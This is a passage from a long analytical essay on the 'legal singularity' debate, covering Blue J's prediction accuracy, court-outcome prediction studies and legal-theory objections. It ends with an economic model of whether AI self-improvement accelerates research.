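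The third stage is the legal singularity, a complete specification of tax law and then of all other law. People would still dispute facts, but once a court had found the facts, Alarie wrote in a passage that Eliot quotes, they would "map on to clear legal consequences". The law would then stay "(more or less) in positive and normative equilibrium", meaning its content would be stable and people would have little reason to want it changed.

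Alarie and Yan (2022), in *Chemoil*, show that separating facts from law in this way is difficult. The fuel company Chemoil had mixed small amounts of gasoline into ethanol and was suing for more than $6 million in tax credits. Blue J's model gave it a 17 per cent chance of winning if the court accepted the government's account, and 82 per cent if Chemoil won three disputed points. Two were largely about facts: whether the gasoline served any purpose besides earning the credits, and whether Chemoil had traded at market prices. The third, whether the credits themselves counted as profit, was a legal question because it depended on whether the statute or older case law applied. The user, not the model, had to answer it. With the gasoline point already won, an answer in Chemoil's favour raised its chances from 49 to 76 per cent.

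### Micro-directives and avoidance

Alarie, Niblett and Yoon, the three founders of Blue J, described a more radical version in "Law in the Future". They expected lawmakers to produce micro-directives, which are instructions that a machine generates for one person in one situation. The lawmaker chooses a goal, such as fewer road deaths for a given increase in travel time. The machine predicts how different speeds would affect that goal, given the weather, the traffic and the driver's experience, and tells the driver the legal speed on that road at that moment. The driver doesn't have to guess what "reasonable" means or obey a limit meant for different conditions. The founders called this "self-driving law".

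Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) applied the idea to tax credits for cutting emissions, and distinguished micro-directives from dynamic rules. If a government wants to halve emissions in ten years, companies must cut them by about 6.7 per cent a year. If they manage only 3 per cent in the first year, a dynamic rule would raise the requirement for the credit to about 7.1 per cent a year for every company over the remaining nine years. A micro-directive would set a separate target for each company, such as a higher one for companies with a higher market value.

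Better prediction could also lead lawmakers to write fewer rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* describes how Montana once replaced its speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, and how the state's supreme court struck the law down because drivers could not tell what it required. If an app could predict what a court would call reasonable, drivers would have fair notice and Montana could keep its standard. Weber notes that the legal scholars John McGinnis and Steven Wasick forecast, for similar reasons, that cheaper computing would make legislatures prefer standards. Their forecast contradicts Alarie's second stage but not his conclusion, because uncertainty would fall either way.

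Tax planning creates a harder problem. Alarie (2020), in *Ahead by a Century*, predicted that complete law would leave effectively no scope for tax avoidance. But governments adopted standards like economic substance partly because taxpayers kept finding transactions that complied with the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose. A taxpayer with the same software as the government can look for the cheapest change to a deal that reverses the predicted answer. Blue J advertised this use, promising that its models could help clients "crack the code". Avoidance would end only if lawmakers could close gaps faster than taxpayers found them, and Alarie's argument gives no reason to think they would.

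### What supports "inevitably"

Alarie wrote, in a sentence that Deakin and Markou reproduce, that the doubters would "inevitably" be "demonstrated empirically to be incorrect". He based this prediction on two trends, more data and better inference. Both have continued since 2016, and computers now read and write legal text far better than they did then.

The trends support "inevitably" only if more information can remove nearly all legal uncertainty, but some of that uncertainty has causes other than missing information. Suppose a court assigns a case by lot to one of five judges, three of whom would allow a deduction and two of whom would refuse it. Before the draw, someone who knows everything about the taxpayer, the statute and all five judges can still expect to predict the outcome correctly only 60 per cent of the time. For predictions to improve, the court would have to change how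 it decides cases.

Lawmakers also create new uncertainty. Congress put the economic substance doctrine into a statute in 2010 because courts disagreed about how to apply it. Twelve years later, Chemoil and the government were arguing about whether the statute covered their case. Data about old law can reduce this uncertainty only when the new law resembles the old. Alarie would need a reason to expect prediction to improve faster than legislatures and taxpayers produce new questions.

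His sentence also has no deadline, so doubters could be right for another fifty years without contradicting it. Although he uses the word "empirically", no test could prove the claim false.

Alarie later became more cautious. He doubted that law would ever be fully determinate, and he told the University of Toronto that people should regard the legal singularity more as a continuing process of improvement than as a final destination. His 2023 article with McCreight and Tucciarone uses "inevitably" again, but only for the claim that growing computing power and wider use of algorithms will affect the legal field. The evidence supports that claim well, and most of his critics would accept it.

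### From a forecast to a case for reform

In their 2023 book, Aidid and Alarie give a reason to want the legal singularity as well as expect it. They argue that legal uncertainty causes much of the law's injustice and that prediction can remove that uncertainty.

They argue that uncertainty about how the law applies sends two sides to court even when they agree about what happened. It also makes advice expensive, because a lawyer must do hours of research before giving a confident answer. Clients cannot tell whether they needed the work or whether it was any good, which gives lawyers power over them, and large companies outbid ordinary people for lawyers' time. The book's remedy is "universal legal literacy", in which anyone can find out their rights and duties immediately.

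Uncertainty is only part of the problem, because a tenant who is certain to win back a deposit may still be unable to pay a lawyer or wait a year for a hearing. Alarie and colleagues closely link the high price of lawyers to complexity. They acknowledge that companies might put the best legal AI behind a paywall, but hope that widespread cheap computing will solve this.

The step from certainty to justice is weaker, because an unjust system can be perfectly predictable. Alarie and his colleagues cite research showing that Black taxpayers in the United States were at least 2.9 times as likely as others to face an audit. A model that learned this pattern would predict audits more accurately and could help the tax authority repeat the injustice. Aidid and Alarie deal with this partly by making justice part of the definition of functional completeness, which would bring "an instantaneous and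 just resolution" of legal questions (quoted in Alschner, *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers*, 2023). Complete law must also be well defined, administered with few errors, and well designed, which means balancing competing public goals.

This makes the goal more attractive but harder to reach by prediction. A forecast of what courts will do can help define the law, but it cannot determine how a legislature should balance lower emissions against the cost to small companies. In the book, human regulators and judges still have a role in such choices. Some legal theorists reject the goal because they think courts do more than announce answers the law already contains. Those who share the goal still need evidence that machines can predict legal outcomes well enough to make it feasible.

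### Blue J's accuracy and its baseline

The best-known evidence came from Alarie's company, Blue J. Alarie and Griffin (2022) describe its method in *Using Machine Learning to Crack the Tax Code*. Researchers chose a tax question with no clear rule, read the past cases and recorded the facts and outcome of each. They then trained a model on most of the cases and tested it on the rest. On average, the models' predictions matched the courts' decisions 94.7 per cent of the time. Every American model, including the one for economic substance, was at least 90 per cent accurate.

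An accuracy figure means little without a baseline, the score that a simple guess would achieve. Alarie and Griffin give the figures needed to estimate one for a tax question. Taxpayers sometimes arrange for a related company to pay the tax on income they earned, and courts and the tax authority rarely allow it. Blue J analysed 297 rulings on the question and found that only 5.8 per cent of those about income from services allowed the arrangement. If the same proportion holds for all 297, someone who always answers "not allowed" would be right 94.2 per cent of the time.

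| Method | Accuracy | Wrong answers in 297 rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "not allowed" | 94.2% | about 17 |
| A model at Blue J's average | 94.7% | about 16 |
| A model at Blue J's minimum | 90.0% | about 30 |

On this question, a model with Blue J's average accuracy would make about one fewer mistake than the simple guess, and a model at the 90 per cent minimum would make more. If taxpayers won half the cases, the simple guess would make about 149 mistakes, and a model with 94.7 per cent accuracy would be a great achievement. Blue J's models probably fall between these extremes. Alarie and Griffin give no baseline for each model, so their average does not show how much the software had learned.

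The samples were also small. If Blue J tested its economic substance model on 50 of its 250 cases and the model predicted 45 correctly, the measured accuracy would be 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 78 to 97 per cent.

Forecasts of undecided cases are a fairer test, and Blue J deserves credit for publishing some. TaxProf Blog (2022) lists several with confidence levels. Blue J was 77 per cent confident that Reserve, an insurance company, would lose its appeal, and Reserve lost in May 2022. Blue J was also right about Cross Refined Coal, a partnership whose tax credits an appeals court upheld that August. However, its column covered recently decided cases as well as pending ones, and a few correct forecasts prove little. It would take well over a hundred to reliably tell a forecaster who is right 75 per cent of the time from one who is right 65 per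 cent of the time.

Blue J had a commercial reason to present its accuracy favourably, and its main product has since changed. In 2023 it released Ask Blue J, a chatbot that answers tax questions and shows its sources. In *A note on who I am*, Alarie now describes the company as a tax research platform with more than 5,000 client organisations. Those clients are evidence that the software is useful, but a tool can save hours of research without making the law more certain.

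### Human rights judgments and Supreme Court votes

Academic researchers published their data and methods. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues studied 584 judgments about torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private life. For each right, they chose equal numbers of cases in which the court had and had not found a violation, so guessing would be right half the time. Their program counted words and short phrases, grouped them into topics, and learned which were associated with violations. It was right in 79 per cent of cases on average.

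The task was easier than most legal work. One of the researchers, Vasileios Lampos, told the Robotics Law Journal that the court was probably the best case study for a yes-or-no prediction because of the "hard binary nature of its decisions". A lawyer advising a client may also need to know how much the client will win, and on what grounds. In *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016), the researchers said they did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers but thought it could help identify patterns quickly.

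Later work on the same court was less encouraging. In 2020 Masha Medvedeva and two colleagues at the University of Groningen predicted violations of nine rights with an average accuracy of 75 per cent. When they trained their program on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, as a practising lawyer would have to, accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent. A program given only the judges' surnames reached 65 per cent, so some of what made the decisions predictable had little to do with the content of the law.

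Researchers have been forecasting US Supreme Court decisions for longer. For the term that began in 2002, Theodore Ruger, Andrew Martin and colleagues compared predictions that a statistical model and a group of legal experts made before the court ruled. The model used six general facts about each case, such as which lower court it came from. It was right 75 per cent of the time, and the experts were right 59 per cent of the time. The court usually reverses around two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so the experts might have done better by always predicting a reversal.

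*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman, extended the test to almost two centuries. They required that all the model's inputs "should be knowable prior to the date of decision", and predicted each term using only earlier ones. The model predicted the outcomes of about 28,000 cases with 70.2 per cent accuracy and individual justices' votes with 71.9 per cent accuracy. Over the most recent century, it beat the best simple guess by nearly 5 per cent. This is solid evidence that a machine can forecast the court, but the improvement is small. If a guess is right 65 per cent of the time, five extra points remove only a seventh of its mistakes.

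None of these results comes close to functional completeness. The Supreme Court is an unfair test in one respect, because it mostly chooses cases on which lower courts disagree. Better language models may also raise the scores. But Alschner sees a problem with using such systems to reach complete law at all, because they produce probabilities, as a lawyer's best guess does, and completeness requires definite answers. He thinks AI predicts better outside the law, where complete data are plentiful. Micro-directives on speed would rely mainly on this kind of prediction, since the machine would forecast accidents rather than court judgments.

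### Facts from after the decision

Most of the research had a more serious fault. To forecast a decision, a program must use only information available before the court made it. Many researchers instead took the facts from the judgment, which a judge writes after deciding who should win. Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, and only 12 (7 per cent) did so, according to *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024).

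Even with the verdict removed, the text of a judgment can reveal the outcome. Suppose an employer dismisses a worker for theft, and a tribunal has to decide whether the manager honestly and reasonably suspected him. If the tribunal rejects the worker's claim, its summary may say that the manager had seen him taking money from the till, although the two sides may have disputed this before the hearing. A program can learn to recognise the confident wording of a judge who has already decided the case. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which examines the UK Employment Tribunal, warns that models can appear to forecast outcomes by using such clues. It also describes research on the human rights court in which models performed worse when they had to use documents from before the judgment.

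Aletras and colleagues knew about this weakness. They took their facts from the published judgments and treated them as a crude substitute for the applications submitted to the court. Their 79 per cent therefore shows that the outcome is related to how the court describes a case, but it overstates what they could have predicted beforehand. Katz and colleagues avoided the problem, and their gain over the baseline was much smaller.

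Blue J's testing had a similar fault. Its researchers took the facts from judgments and were supposed to "read between the lines". Testing on held-back cases shows whether a model has merely memorised its examples, but the facts of those cases also came from judges who had already decided them. The 94.7 per cent figure therefore measures how well the models did after a court had settled the facts. A client needs advice before then, and at that stage the answer for Chemoil was between 17 and 82 per cent.

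*On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) found that a leading model was much worse at predicting which human rights complaints would fail than which would succeed. Someone deciding whether to go to court needs to know both. The standard task gives a program the facts and asks which rights the court found a state had violated. If the program predicts that the state did not violate a right, it may be correct only because the applicant never complained about that right. The researchers separated these cases from complaints that the court had rejected. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, the model scored 75 on successful complaints but only 10 on unsuccessful ones, which was worse than random guessing.

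### Disputes that never reach court

Even a perfect record of judgments would be a biased sample of legal disputes. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can see who would win, they usually settle to save the cost of a trial. The cases that courts decide are therefore closer than most. A model trained on them may give poor advice about ordinary disputes, but its accuracy on decided cases may also understate its usefulness elsewhere.

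Better prediction would make the difference larger. Suppose a model correctly predicts 99 per cent of 900 clear disputes and 60 per cent of 100 close ones. If all 1,000 go to court, it is right about 95 per cent of the time. If both sides consult it and settle the clear disputes, only the close ones go to court, and its accuracy in court cases falls to 60 per cent, even though the software is as good as before and people have gained a great deal from it.

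The developers would then have 100 new rulings to learn from each year instead of 1,000. Old rulings would remain useful while the law and the transactions stayed the same, but tax law changes often. In the extreme version of Alarie's forecast, no cases reach court, so nobody can check whether a judge would still agree with the model. Lawyers might keep following its predictions simply because everyone else does, which would make the law very certain even though the model was no longer predicting what courts would decide.

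According to *The law is a promising area for AI*, Alarie expects fewer trials and recognises that people might bring carefully chosen cases to push the law in a direction they favour. Such cases would provide new data, but mostly on questions that interest groups will pay to litigate. Tax authorities could publish more of their own rulings, though a model trained on those would learn the government's view of the law. A legislature could send a random sample of disputes to court to keep the models up to date, but some people would then have to fight cases they would rather settle.

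## Objections from legal theory and the replies, 2020 to 2026

Legal theorists have doubts about the legal singularity that better accuracy figures would not settle. Many of these doubts appeared in *Is Law Computable?* (2020), a collection that Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou edited at Cambridge. Aidid and Alarie answered in the fifth chapter of their book. *The Legal Singularity (Ch. 5)*, a summary from Alarie's company, Blue J, divides the critics into two groups. One thinks computation leaves out something important about legal reasoning. The other thinks the legal singularity would damage the rule of law, the principle that known and general rules should bind everyone, including those in power.

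### Courts make categories as they apply them

In their chapter "Ex Machina Lex", Markou and Deakin argue that law has no outside standard for checking whether a classification is correct. By contrast, a program that learns to recognise cats is trained on photographs with correct labels, which engineers call the ground truth. Someone can check a doubtful label because whether the animal was a cat doesn't depend on what anybody wrote down. But suppose a court must decide whether a courier who works through an app is an employee. The court compares the courier with people in earlier rulings, and its decision slightly changes what "employee" means in the next case. As Markou restates the argument, the legal system itself generates the truth against which it tests its classifications.

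Prediction is still possible. People forecast share prices with some success, even though those prices also exist only through the trading that sets them. But because courts set the labels, a model that matches their past labels has learned only what courts have done so far, and courts can change the labels.

In a later article, Deakin and Markou distinguished two things that courts do. One is correcting legal mistakes through appeals and repeated litigation. They called this backpropagation, after a step in training neural networks. In that step, the program compares its answer with the known answer, traces the error back through the network, and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. The other is extending existing precedents to new facts, where a court may break with precedent in doing so. They called this forward-propagation, although engineers use that term for simply running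 an input through a network. They think that machine learning can model the correction of errors but not the extension of precedent.

A Scottish case shows the difference. In 1929 judges in Edinburgh rejected claims over dead mice allegedly found in bottles of ginger beer, because the manufacturer had no contract with the people suing. A model trained on those rulings would have predicted that May Donoghue would lose when she sued over a snail in her ginger beer. In 1932 the House of Lords decided by three votes to two that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who consume their products. The majority used older cases to justify a principle that those cases had not clearly stated.

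The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Markou quotes, adds that a top court's ruling can change the result in every similar case at once, whereas in machine learning "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". If a model has learned from 200 rulings that went one way, one contrary ruling hardly changes it. This was a serious weakness in the prediction software of 2020, but a system that reads the new judgment and recognises which court issued it can give it the proper weight.

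Aidid and Alarie treat this kind of criticism as a defence of keeping the law mysterious. Markou reports that their answer has three parts. First, they object that the critics make judges and lawyers into an elite who decipher the law for everyone else, and that praising legal reasoning as experimentation ignores the litigants whose "life, liberty or property" is at stake. Second, they cite studies of American federal courts to argue that the reasoning the critics admire produces predictable injustice, particularly for women and people of colour. Third, they say that computational law works from established rules and established facts, as lawyers do.

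The last part covers cases in which the rules and the facts are already established, but people often go to court because they are not. Deakin and Markou quote the researchers Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, who wrote that judges must find acceptable solutions exactly where "the facts, the rules, or how they fit together are controversial". In Blue J's own model of the Chemoil case, the user had to answer a disputed legal question before the model could give a useful forecast. The evidence of injustice is a good reason to change how courts work, though a model may repeat the injustice, as happened with the tax audits of Black Americans.

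Better AI has since weakened Deakin and Markou's claim about what machines can do. Alschner observed in his 2023 review that GPT-4 could already give cogent legal advice, and that the book barely mentions such models. A language model can now draft an argument that extends a precedent to new facts. But the Lords' ruling changed the law because the Lords had the authority to change it, which even a very good draft lacks. If people gave a machine that authority, its answer to a new question would be a decision about what the law should become. A legal system could reach functional completeness this way, but machines would then be making law, which needs a justification other than accurate prediction.

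### Law that reacts to prediction

Jennifer Cobbe, a scholar of law and technology, argued in the collection that law is reflexive. Weber quotes her explanation that reflexive things "bend back on themselves". Society and the law shape each other. Suppose landlords use software that predicts tenants who complain about damp will win only a fifth of their cases. More landlords refuse to settle, some tenants stop complaining, and the next year's records contain fewer complaints. A model trained on those records is partly learning the effects of its own earlier forecasts.

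Cobbe also objected that automation brings market priorities, such as speed and saving money, into the heart of law. Weber gives the example of two economists who cited the high cost of judging to justify their proposal to replace judges with "digital courts", although the American federal courts cost only about 0.03 per cent of national income. But this figure leaves out people's own legal bills, which are Aidid and Alarie's main complaint.

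In her chapter "Not a Single Singularity", Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, rejected the idea that a single path leads from today's legal software to full automation. Legal work includes finding documents, advising clients, establishing facts and giving judgment, and a machine may do some of these well and others badly. A machine's ability to do a task also doesn't settle whether a legal system should let it.

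Aidid and Alarie answer criticism about social context by saying that computational law can reduce legal uncertainty even if it does not replace human judgment. This is a sensible reply to the claim that the software is useless, but it does little to answer Bennett Moses, because everything she says is compatible with software reducing uncertainty in some tasks. It also doesn't resolve the circularity Cobbe describes, since forecasts change behaviour more as more people rely on them.

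### Text that people can contest

Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher in Brussels, thinks the written form of law protects people. Markou lists four features of legal text that matter in Hildebrandt's account: natural language is ambiguous, legal concepts are open-ended, norms allow more than one interpretation, and people can contest how officials apply them. In Hildebrandt's view, legal certainty "thrives on the need to interpret, the ability to contest" and the need for someone to decide in the end.

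Hildebrandt's chapter in the collection warns in its title that law in the form of code means "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past". Suppose a statute says that a rented home must be fit to live in. During a heatwave, a tenant can argue that a top-floor flat without ventilation is unfit, even if the legislature never considered heat. The landlord can argue the opposite, and a judge has to choose and give reasons. A program that checks only for running water, a heater and a working lock would classify the flat as fit and give the tenant no way to argue about the heat.

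Aidid and Alarie can deny that they want frozen law. Their chapter on complete law has a section called "Complete, as in No Gaps – Not Complete, as in Done", according to the University of Toronto Press contents list. They also point out that complex law and poor access to legal information already shut many people out. For example, a tenant who does not know that a statute exists gains little from a right to contest its meaning.

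That reply shows that the protection is unequal, but not that it is useless, because one tenant who finds a lawyer and wins can change the rule for everyone who rents a hot flat. Hildebrandt's objection applies more strongly to some legal software than to other kinds. An app that tells the tenant how a judge would probably read "fit to live in" leaves the statute unchanged and may help the tenant use it. A micro-directive replaces that open-ended text with an instruction, which removes the wording the tenant would have argued about.

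Philosophers of law are still debating whether human and machine reasoning differ in kind. In *Law's Rule*, Gerald Postema warned against replacing legal judgment with AI. In *Deconstructing the Dichotomy*, Aytekin agrees that AI threatens deliberation and participation in law, but draws partly on Holmes to challenge Postema's strict division between human and computational reasoning. If Aytekin is right, objections like Hildebrandt's should rest on people's ability to take part in decisions about them, which matters even if a machine reasons like a judge.

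### Weber's imaginary software

Robert Weber, a law professor at Georgia State University, accepted for the sake of argument that the technology would work. He imagined a program called Singulatim, Latin for "one by one", that could tell anyone how the law would apply to them. A power company could use it to write the licence application most likely to succeed. A charity could use it to advise young Black men in heavily policed neighbourhoods on how to avoid encounters with the law. People would have to run the program to get an answer, because nobody could work out its reasoning by a shorter route.

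Weber then asks whether such a system would satisfy the rule of law, which he thinks requires law to be predictable and universal. The weak form of predictability, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, requires only that people can foresee how the law will treat them, so that they can plan. In the strong form, from John Locke, predictability matters because it restrains rulers, so officials must act under public laws that citizens can understand, challenge and, at least in principle, consent to.

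A dictator who regularly published a book of arbitrary commands would provide weak predictability. People would know what the dictator would punish but could not demand a reason. Weber fears that Singulatim would do the same, because it would give people answers but no reasons they could dispute. Removing human discretion would not remove arbitrary power if the software's developers had built arbitrary choices into it.

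Markou reports Aidid and Alarie's reply that the predictability Weber defends is already a fiction. Research shows that citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to say what the law is, and the volume of statutes and precedents makes it practically inaccessible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks present law satisfies the weak form, but Weber is more concerned with the strong form. People who have never read the tax code still benefit if a court can make a tax official justify a demand.

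A better reply, in Blue J's summary, is that some critics do not fully account for how legal processes and other institutions uphold the rule of law. Singulatim, Weber's imaginary system, could exist alongside elections, a free press and courts that require reasons. Weber accepts that democracy could supply some of the legitimacy that the rule of law had lost, but he also assumes that people would eventually have to leave even the correction of errors to the algorithms. Aidid and Alarie keep human judges and regulators, so Singulatim is more extreme than the system they propose.

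His objection about universality has two parts. The first is that the software would copy existing inequality and make it permanent. It might predict that a Black victim of police violence would lose a lawsuit that a white victim could win, or that a graduate of a famous university had a better chance of a banking licence than an equally qualified rival. Social scientists and reformers can treat such patterns as faults to correct, but in a system that nobody could revise, they would become settled law.

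The other part of Weber's objection would apply even if the software had no such bias. Weber thinks that universal law depends on treating people as members of one community who have more in common than divides them. Data analysis is used to find differences between people. He argues that ideas such as universal rights might stop making sense if every person received their own rules.

Aidid and Alarie answer that courts and legislatures already treat people differently. Negligence law holds surgeons to a higher standard than passers-by, and tax law distinguishes between people in different circumstances. They also cite the legal scholar Angela Harris, who argued that claims made for everyone often depend on the silence of particular groups. They suggest that equality that accounts for people's circumstances may be a better aim than treating everyone identically.

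The examples show that universal law need not give everyone the same instruction. But the surgeon and the passer-by can both read the general principle that explains why their duties differ. A driver limited to 43 kilometres an hour while the next may do 51 is in a similar position only if the government can state a principle that produces both limits. If it can, Weber's deeper worry about universality is much weaker. Software can also help expose bias, as Weber acknowledges in describing research that uses machine learning to detect irrelevant influences on judges. This reduces inequality only if someone then has the power to change the result.

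In *Critiquing Legal Futurism and Imagining a Radical, Emancipatory Legal Liberalism*, Weber concludes with a call for new legal institutions, built on transparency, precaution and democratic participation, to counter arbitrary rule by algorithm. This suggests that he thinks people can reduce the danger through design.

### Markou's claim that it would no longer be law

Markou returned to the debate in June 2026 because he thought that Aidid and Alarie had misread his earlier work with Deakin. He divides their book's argument into four steps. The first three are the claims that uncertainty causes injustice, that removing it is good and that machines can remove it. The fourth is a defence that sorts all critics into two camps. He accepts that law today is expensive, slow and unequal, but argues that their proposal would move important choices into software contracts and purchasing decisions,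 which are even less open to the public than courts are.

His own objection draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as a system that reproduces itself. Judgments rely on earlier judgments, statutes amend earlier statutes, and a new statement counts as legal because it connects to earlier legal statements. The system sorts conduct into legal and illegal using procedures and doctrines, and it makes and revises the doctrines itself. Outside events affect it only after someone has put them into legal terms, for example by bringing a claim.

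Luhmann also distinguished two kinds of expectation. People revise a weather forecast when it turns out to be wrong, but when someone steals a bicycle, they keep the rule against theft and treat the act as a breach. Markou argues that law needs hearings, reasons and appeals to maintain its rules in this way while leaving them open to change. These procedures take time, which he regards as part of how law works rather than as waste. In his view, a system that continually updates its instructions from incoming data would revise legal rules the way people revise forecasts.

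Markou's description is only partly true of micro-directives. A legislature that tells a machine to reduce road deaths does not abandon that goal whenever deaths rise. The goal remains a rule in Luhmann's sense, and only the speed limit for each driver changes with the data. The description would fit better if the machine also adjusted the goal, or if its designers chose the goal without saying so.

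Markou argues that the choices would move to the designers. An official may still decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit, but the designers have already chosen which records count as income, what score triggers an investigation and how the program treats missing data. A court can review the official's decision more easily than those choices. He cites the disputes over SyRI in the Netherlands, SCHUFA in Germany and Robodebt in Australia as early signs of the problem.

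He calls the result "engineered autopoiesis", meaning a system that reproduces itself and still uses the language of rules and facts but no longer works as law has worked. He compares it to a social media platform that detects a forbidden post, judges it and removes it in one automated process, then sends any appeal through much the same system. He concludes that people should refuse the legal singularity because what it promises "is no longer law".

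### Appeal, amendment and the meaning of "law"

Much of Markou's objection depends on what people could do about a decision they disliked. Suppose a machine fines a driver who was speeding to take an injured child to hospital. If the driver can appeal only to the same model, it will probably repeat its decision, and Markou calls such an appeal "a loop". He proposes a right to a second system, run by a different body under different rules. He also wants pauses between detecting an offence, deciding on it and enforcing the penalty, and a way for the public to challenge the categories and thresholds in the software.

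People would still give reasons, hear arguments and revise the rules if the driver could take the case to a human judge who could set aside the machine's formula, and if the legislature could amend that formula. Markou says that even a perfectly accurate and transparent system would change how judges work, because they would have to justify departing from its predictions. That pressure is real, but sentencing guidelines and influential textbooks create it too. He accepts that law remained law after the adoption of writing and printing, and that the trouble begins only when technology replaces legal communication. He leaves it to politics to decide where to draw that line.

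Markou expects that once an agency has built its work around a program, replacing the program will cost so much that the agency will keep even a bad one. Formal rights to appeal and override the program's decisions would not weaken this objection if people rarely used them. If people used them regularly, the objection would become advice about good design.

These safeguards also bring back some of the uncertainty that Aidid and Alarie want to remove, because each one adds a way to reopen an answer. If judges overturn one answer in every hundred, and nobody can tell in advance which one, each answer carries a 1 per cent risk of being wrong. Their definition of functional completeness allows for this risk, because it covers only "practically" every question.

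The claim that the result would not be law also depends on Luhmann's account of law, which other theorists reject. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a legal system exists where officials share a test for deciding which rules count as law. If officials accepted a program's answers as binding, those answers could be valid law on Hart's account, though they might be bad law. Hart insisted that people must still judge a legal system's demands morally. Deakin and Markou quoted him on this in 2020, and feared that AI judges would make such scrutiny a poor safeguard against abuses of power.

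Markou grants that automated decisions could be formally valid. He also admits that real-time directives might be better than legal reasoning, and says this would be worth debating. His conclusion about the word "law" therefore cannot show that people would be worse off. To show that, he argues that complex societies benefit when law, science and the economy each keep their own way of working. Readers who doubt this theory can still accept a simpler argument, which Hildebrandt and Weber also make, that people need to be able to challenge whoever has power over them.

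### Which objections better AI would answer

Eliot argues that if legal certainty defines the legal singularity, any technology that removed legal uncertainty would produce it, not just machine learning with large amounts of data. An objection to a particular method may therefore fail when a better method appears. He links the legal singularity to a scale of how independently AI can carry out legal reasoning, and its prospects change as systems move up the scale.

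Alschner objects that predictive models give only probabilities. He notes that programs that apply fixed logical rules can give definite answers, and that the Canadian government has tested writing laws as code. But people find it laborious, and often impossible, to turn messy law into such rules. A much more capable AI might be able to do it.

| Objection | What it disputes | Effect of much more capable AI |
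|---|---|---|
| Machine learning makes too many errors | Feasibility | Would mostly lapse |
| Models cannot extend precedent to new facts | Feasibility | Would lapse as a claim about skill, but not about authority |
| Some legal tasks are harder to automate than others | Feasibility and desirability | Would lapse only as a claim about skill |
| People change their behaviour in response to predictions | Feasibility and desirability | Would remain |
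| People need legal text that they can contest | Desirability | Would remain |
| Predictable rule can still be arbitrary or unequal | Desirability | Would remain, though clearer explanations could help |
| The result would no longer be law | Desirability and the definition of law | Would remain for those who accept the definition |

Weber's objection could also become an objection about feasibility. In a footnote, he suggests that law may be predictable partly because people regard it as legitimate and mostly obey it. If they stopped seeing it as legitimate, they might resist or evade it in ways the software had not been trained to predict. A more capable machine might forecast the resistance, but the society would still be in conflict with its laws.

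Markou expects many of today's technical limits to disappear, but he points out that the legal singularity would need machines that observe social life comprehensively, predict human conduct in real time and enforce instructions continuously. Companies and governments could use the same abilities for policing, employment, finance and many other purposes. A legal singularity would therefore arrive in a society that AI had already changed in other ways. Aidid and Alarie base their case for it on the faults of today's courts and the price of today's lawyers, both of which could be very different by then.

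## Self-improvement modelled and measured, 2017 to 2026

How much AI will have changed society by then depends partly on whether it speeds up the research that produces it. Good claimed that this feedback would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, and philosophers replied that the outcome depends on the returns to research. Economists had been measuring such returns in other industries for decades. From 2017 they applied similar methods to AI and restated Good's claim as a condition that can be tested against data.

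### The condition for acceleration

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model in which the speed of technical progress depends on the number of researchers and the level the technology has already reached. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, using A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, A rose 700-fold, as measured by how much better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

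Raising A can make further improvements easier, because researchers have better tools, or harder, because they have already found the easy ideas. Economists describe the net effect with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If a 1 per cent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 per cent, the elasticity is 0.8.

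With a fixed number of researchers, the level of technology, A, improves at the rate dA/dt = cA^ε, where c is a constant and ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when A rises by 1 per cent. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, cA^(ε−1). If ε is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates by itself. If ε equals 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If ε is less than 1, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls.

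Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the one before. That is about 0.87 times as long when ε is 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long when ε is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

| | ε = 0.8 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third doubling | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
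| Tenth doubling | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| All further doublings included | no limit | no limit | 7.7 years |

At 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and A would double infinitely many times in less than eight years. At 0.8, A still grows a thousandfold in twenty years. As with Modis's curves, rough data on the first two or three doublings would not distinguish the three cases.

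In older industries such as farming and semiconductors, which Thorstad used as examples, the elasticity has been well below 1. AI could differ because better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then do some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the one in Jones's model. If the elasticity is 0.6 when humans do all the research, and more capable AI adds 0.5, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up instead of slowing down as it would with human researchers alone.

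*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production and research as collections of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines get better at their tasks, the remaining human tasks take up more of the time and cost, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady, which may be why a century of automation has not made it explosive. If they take over every research task, human work no longer limits research and growth can become explosive.

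### Experiments as a bottleneck

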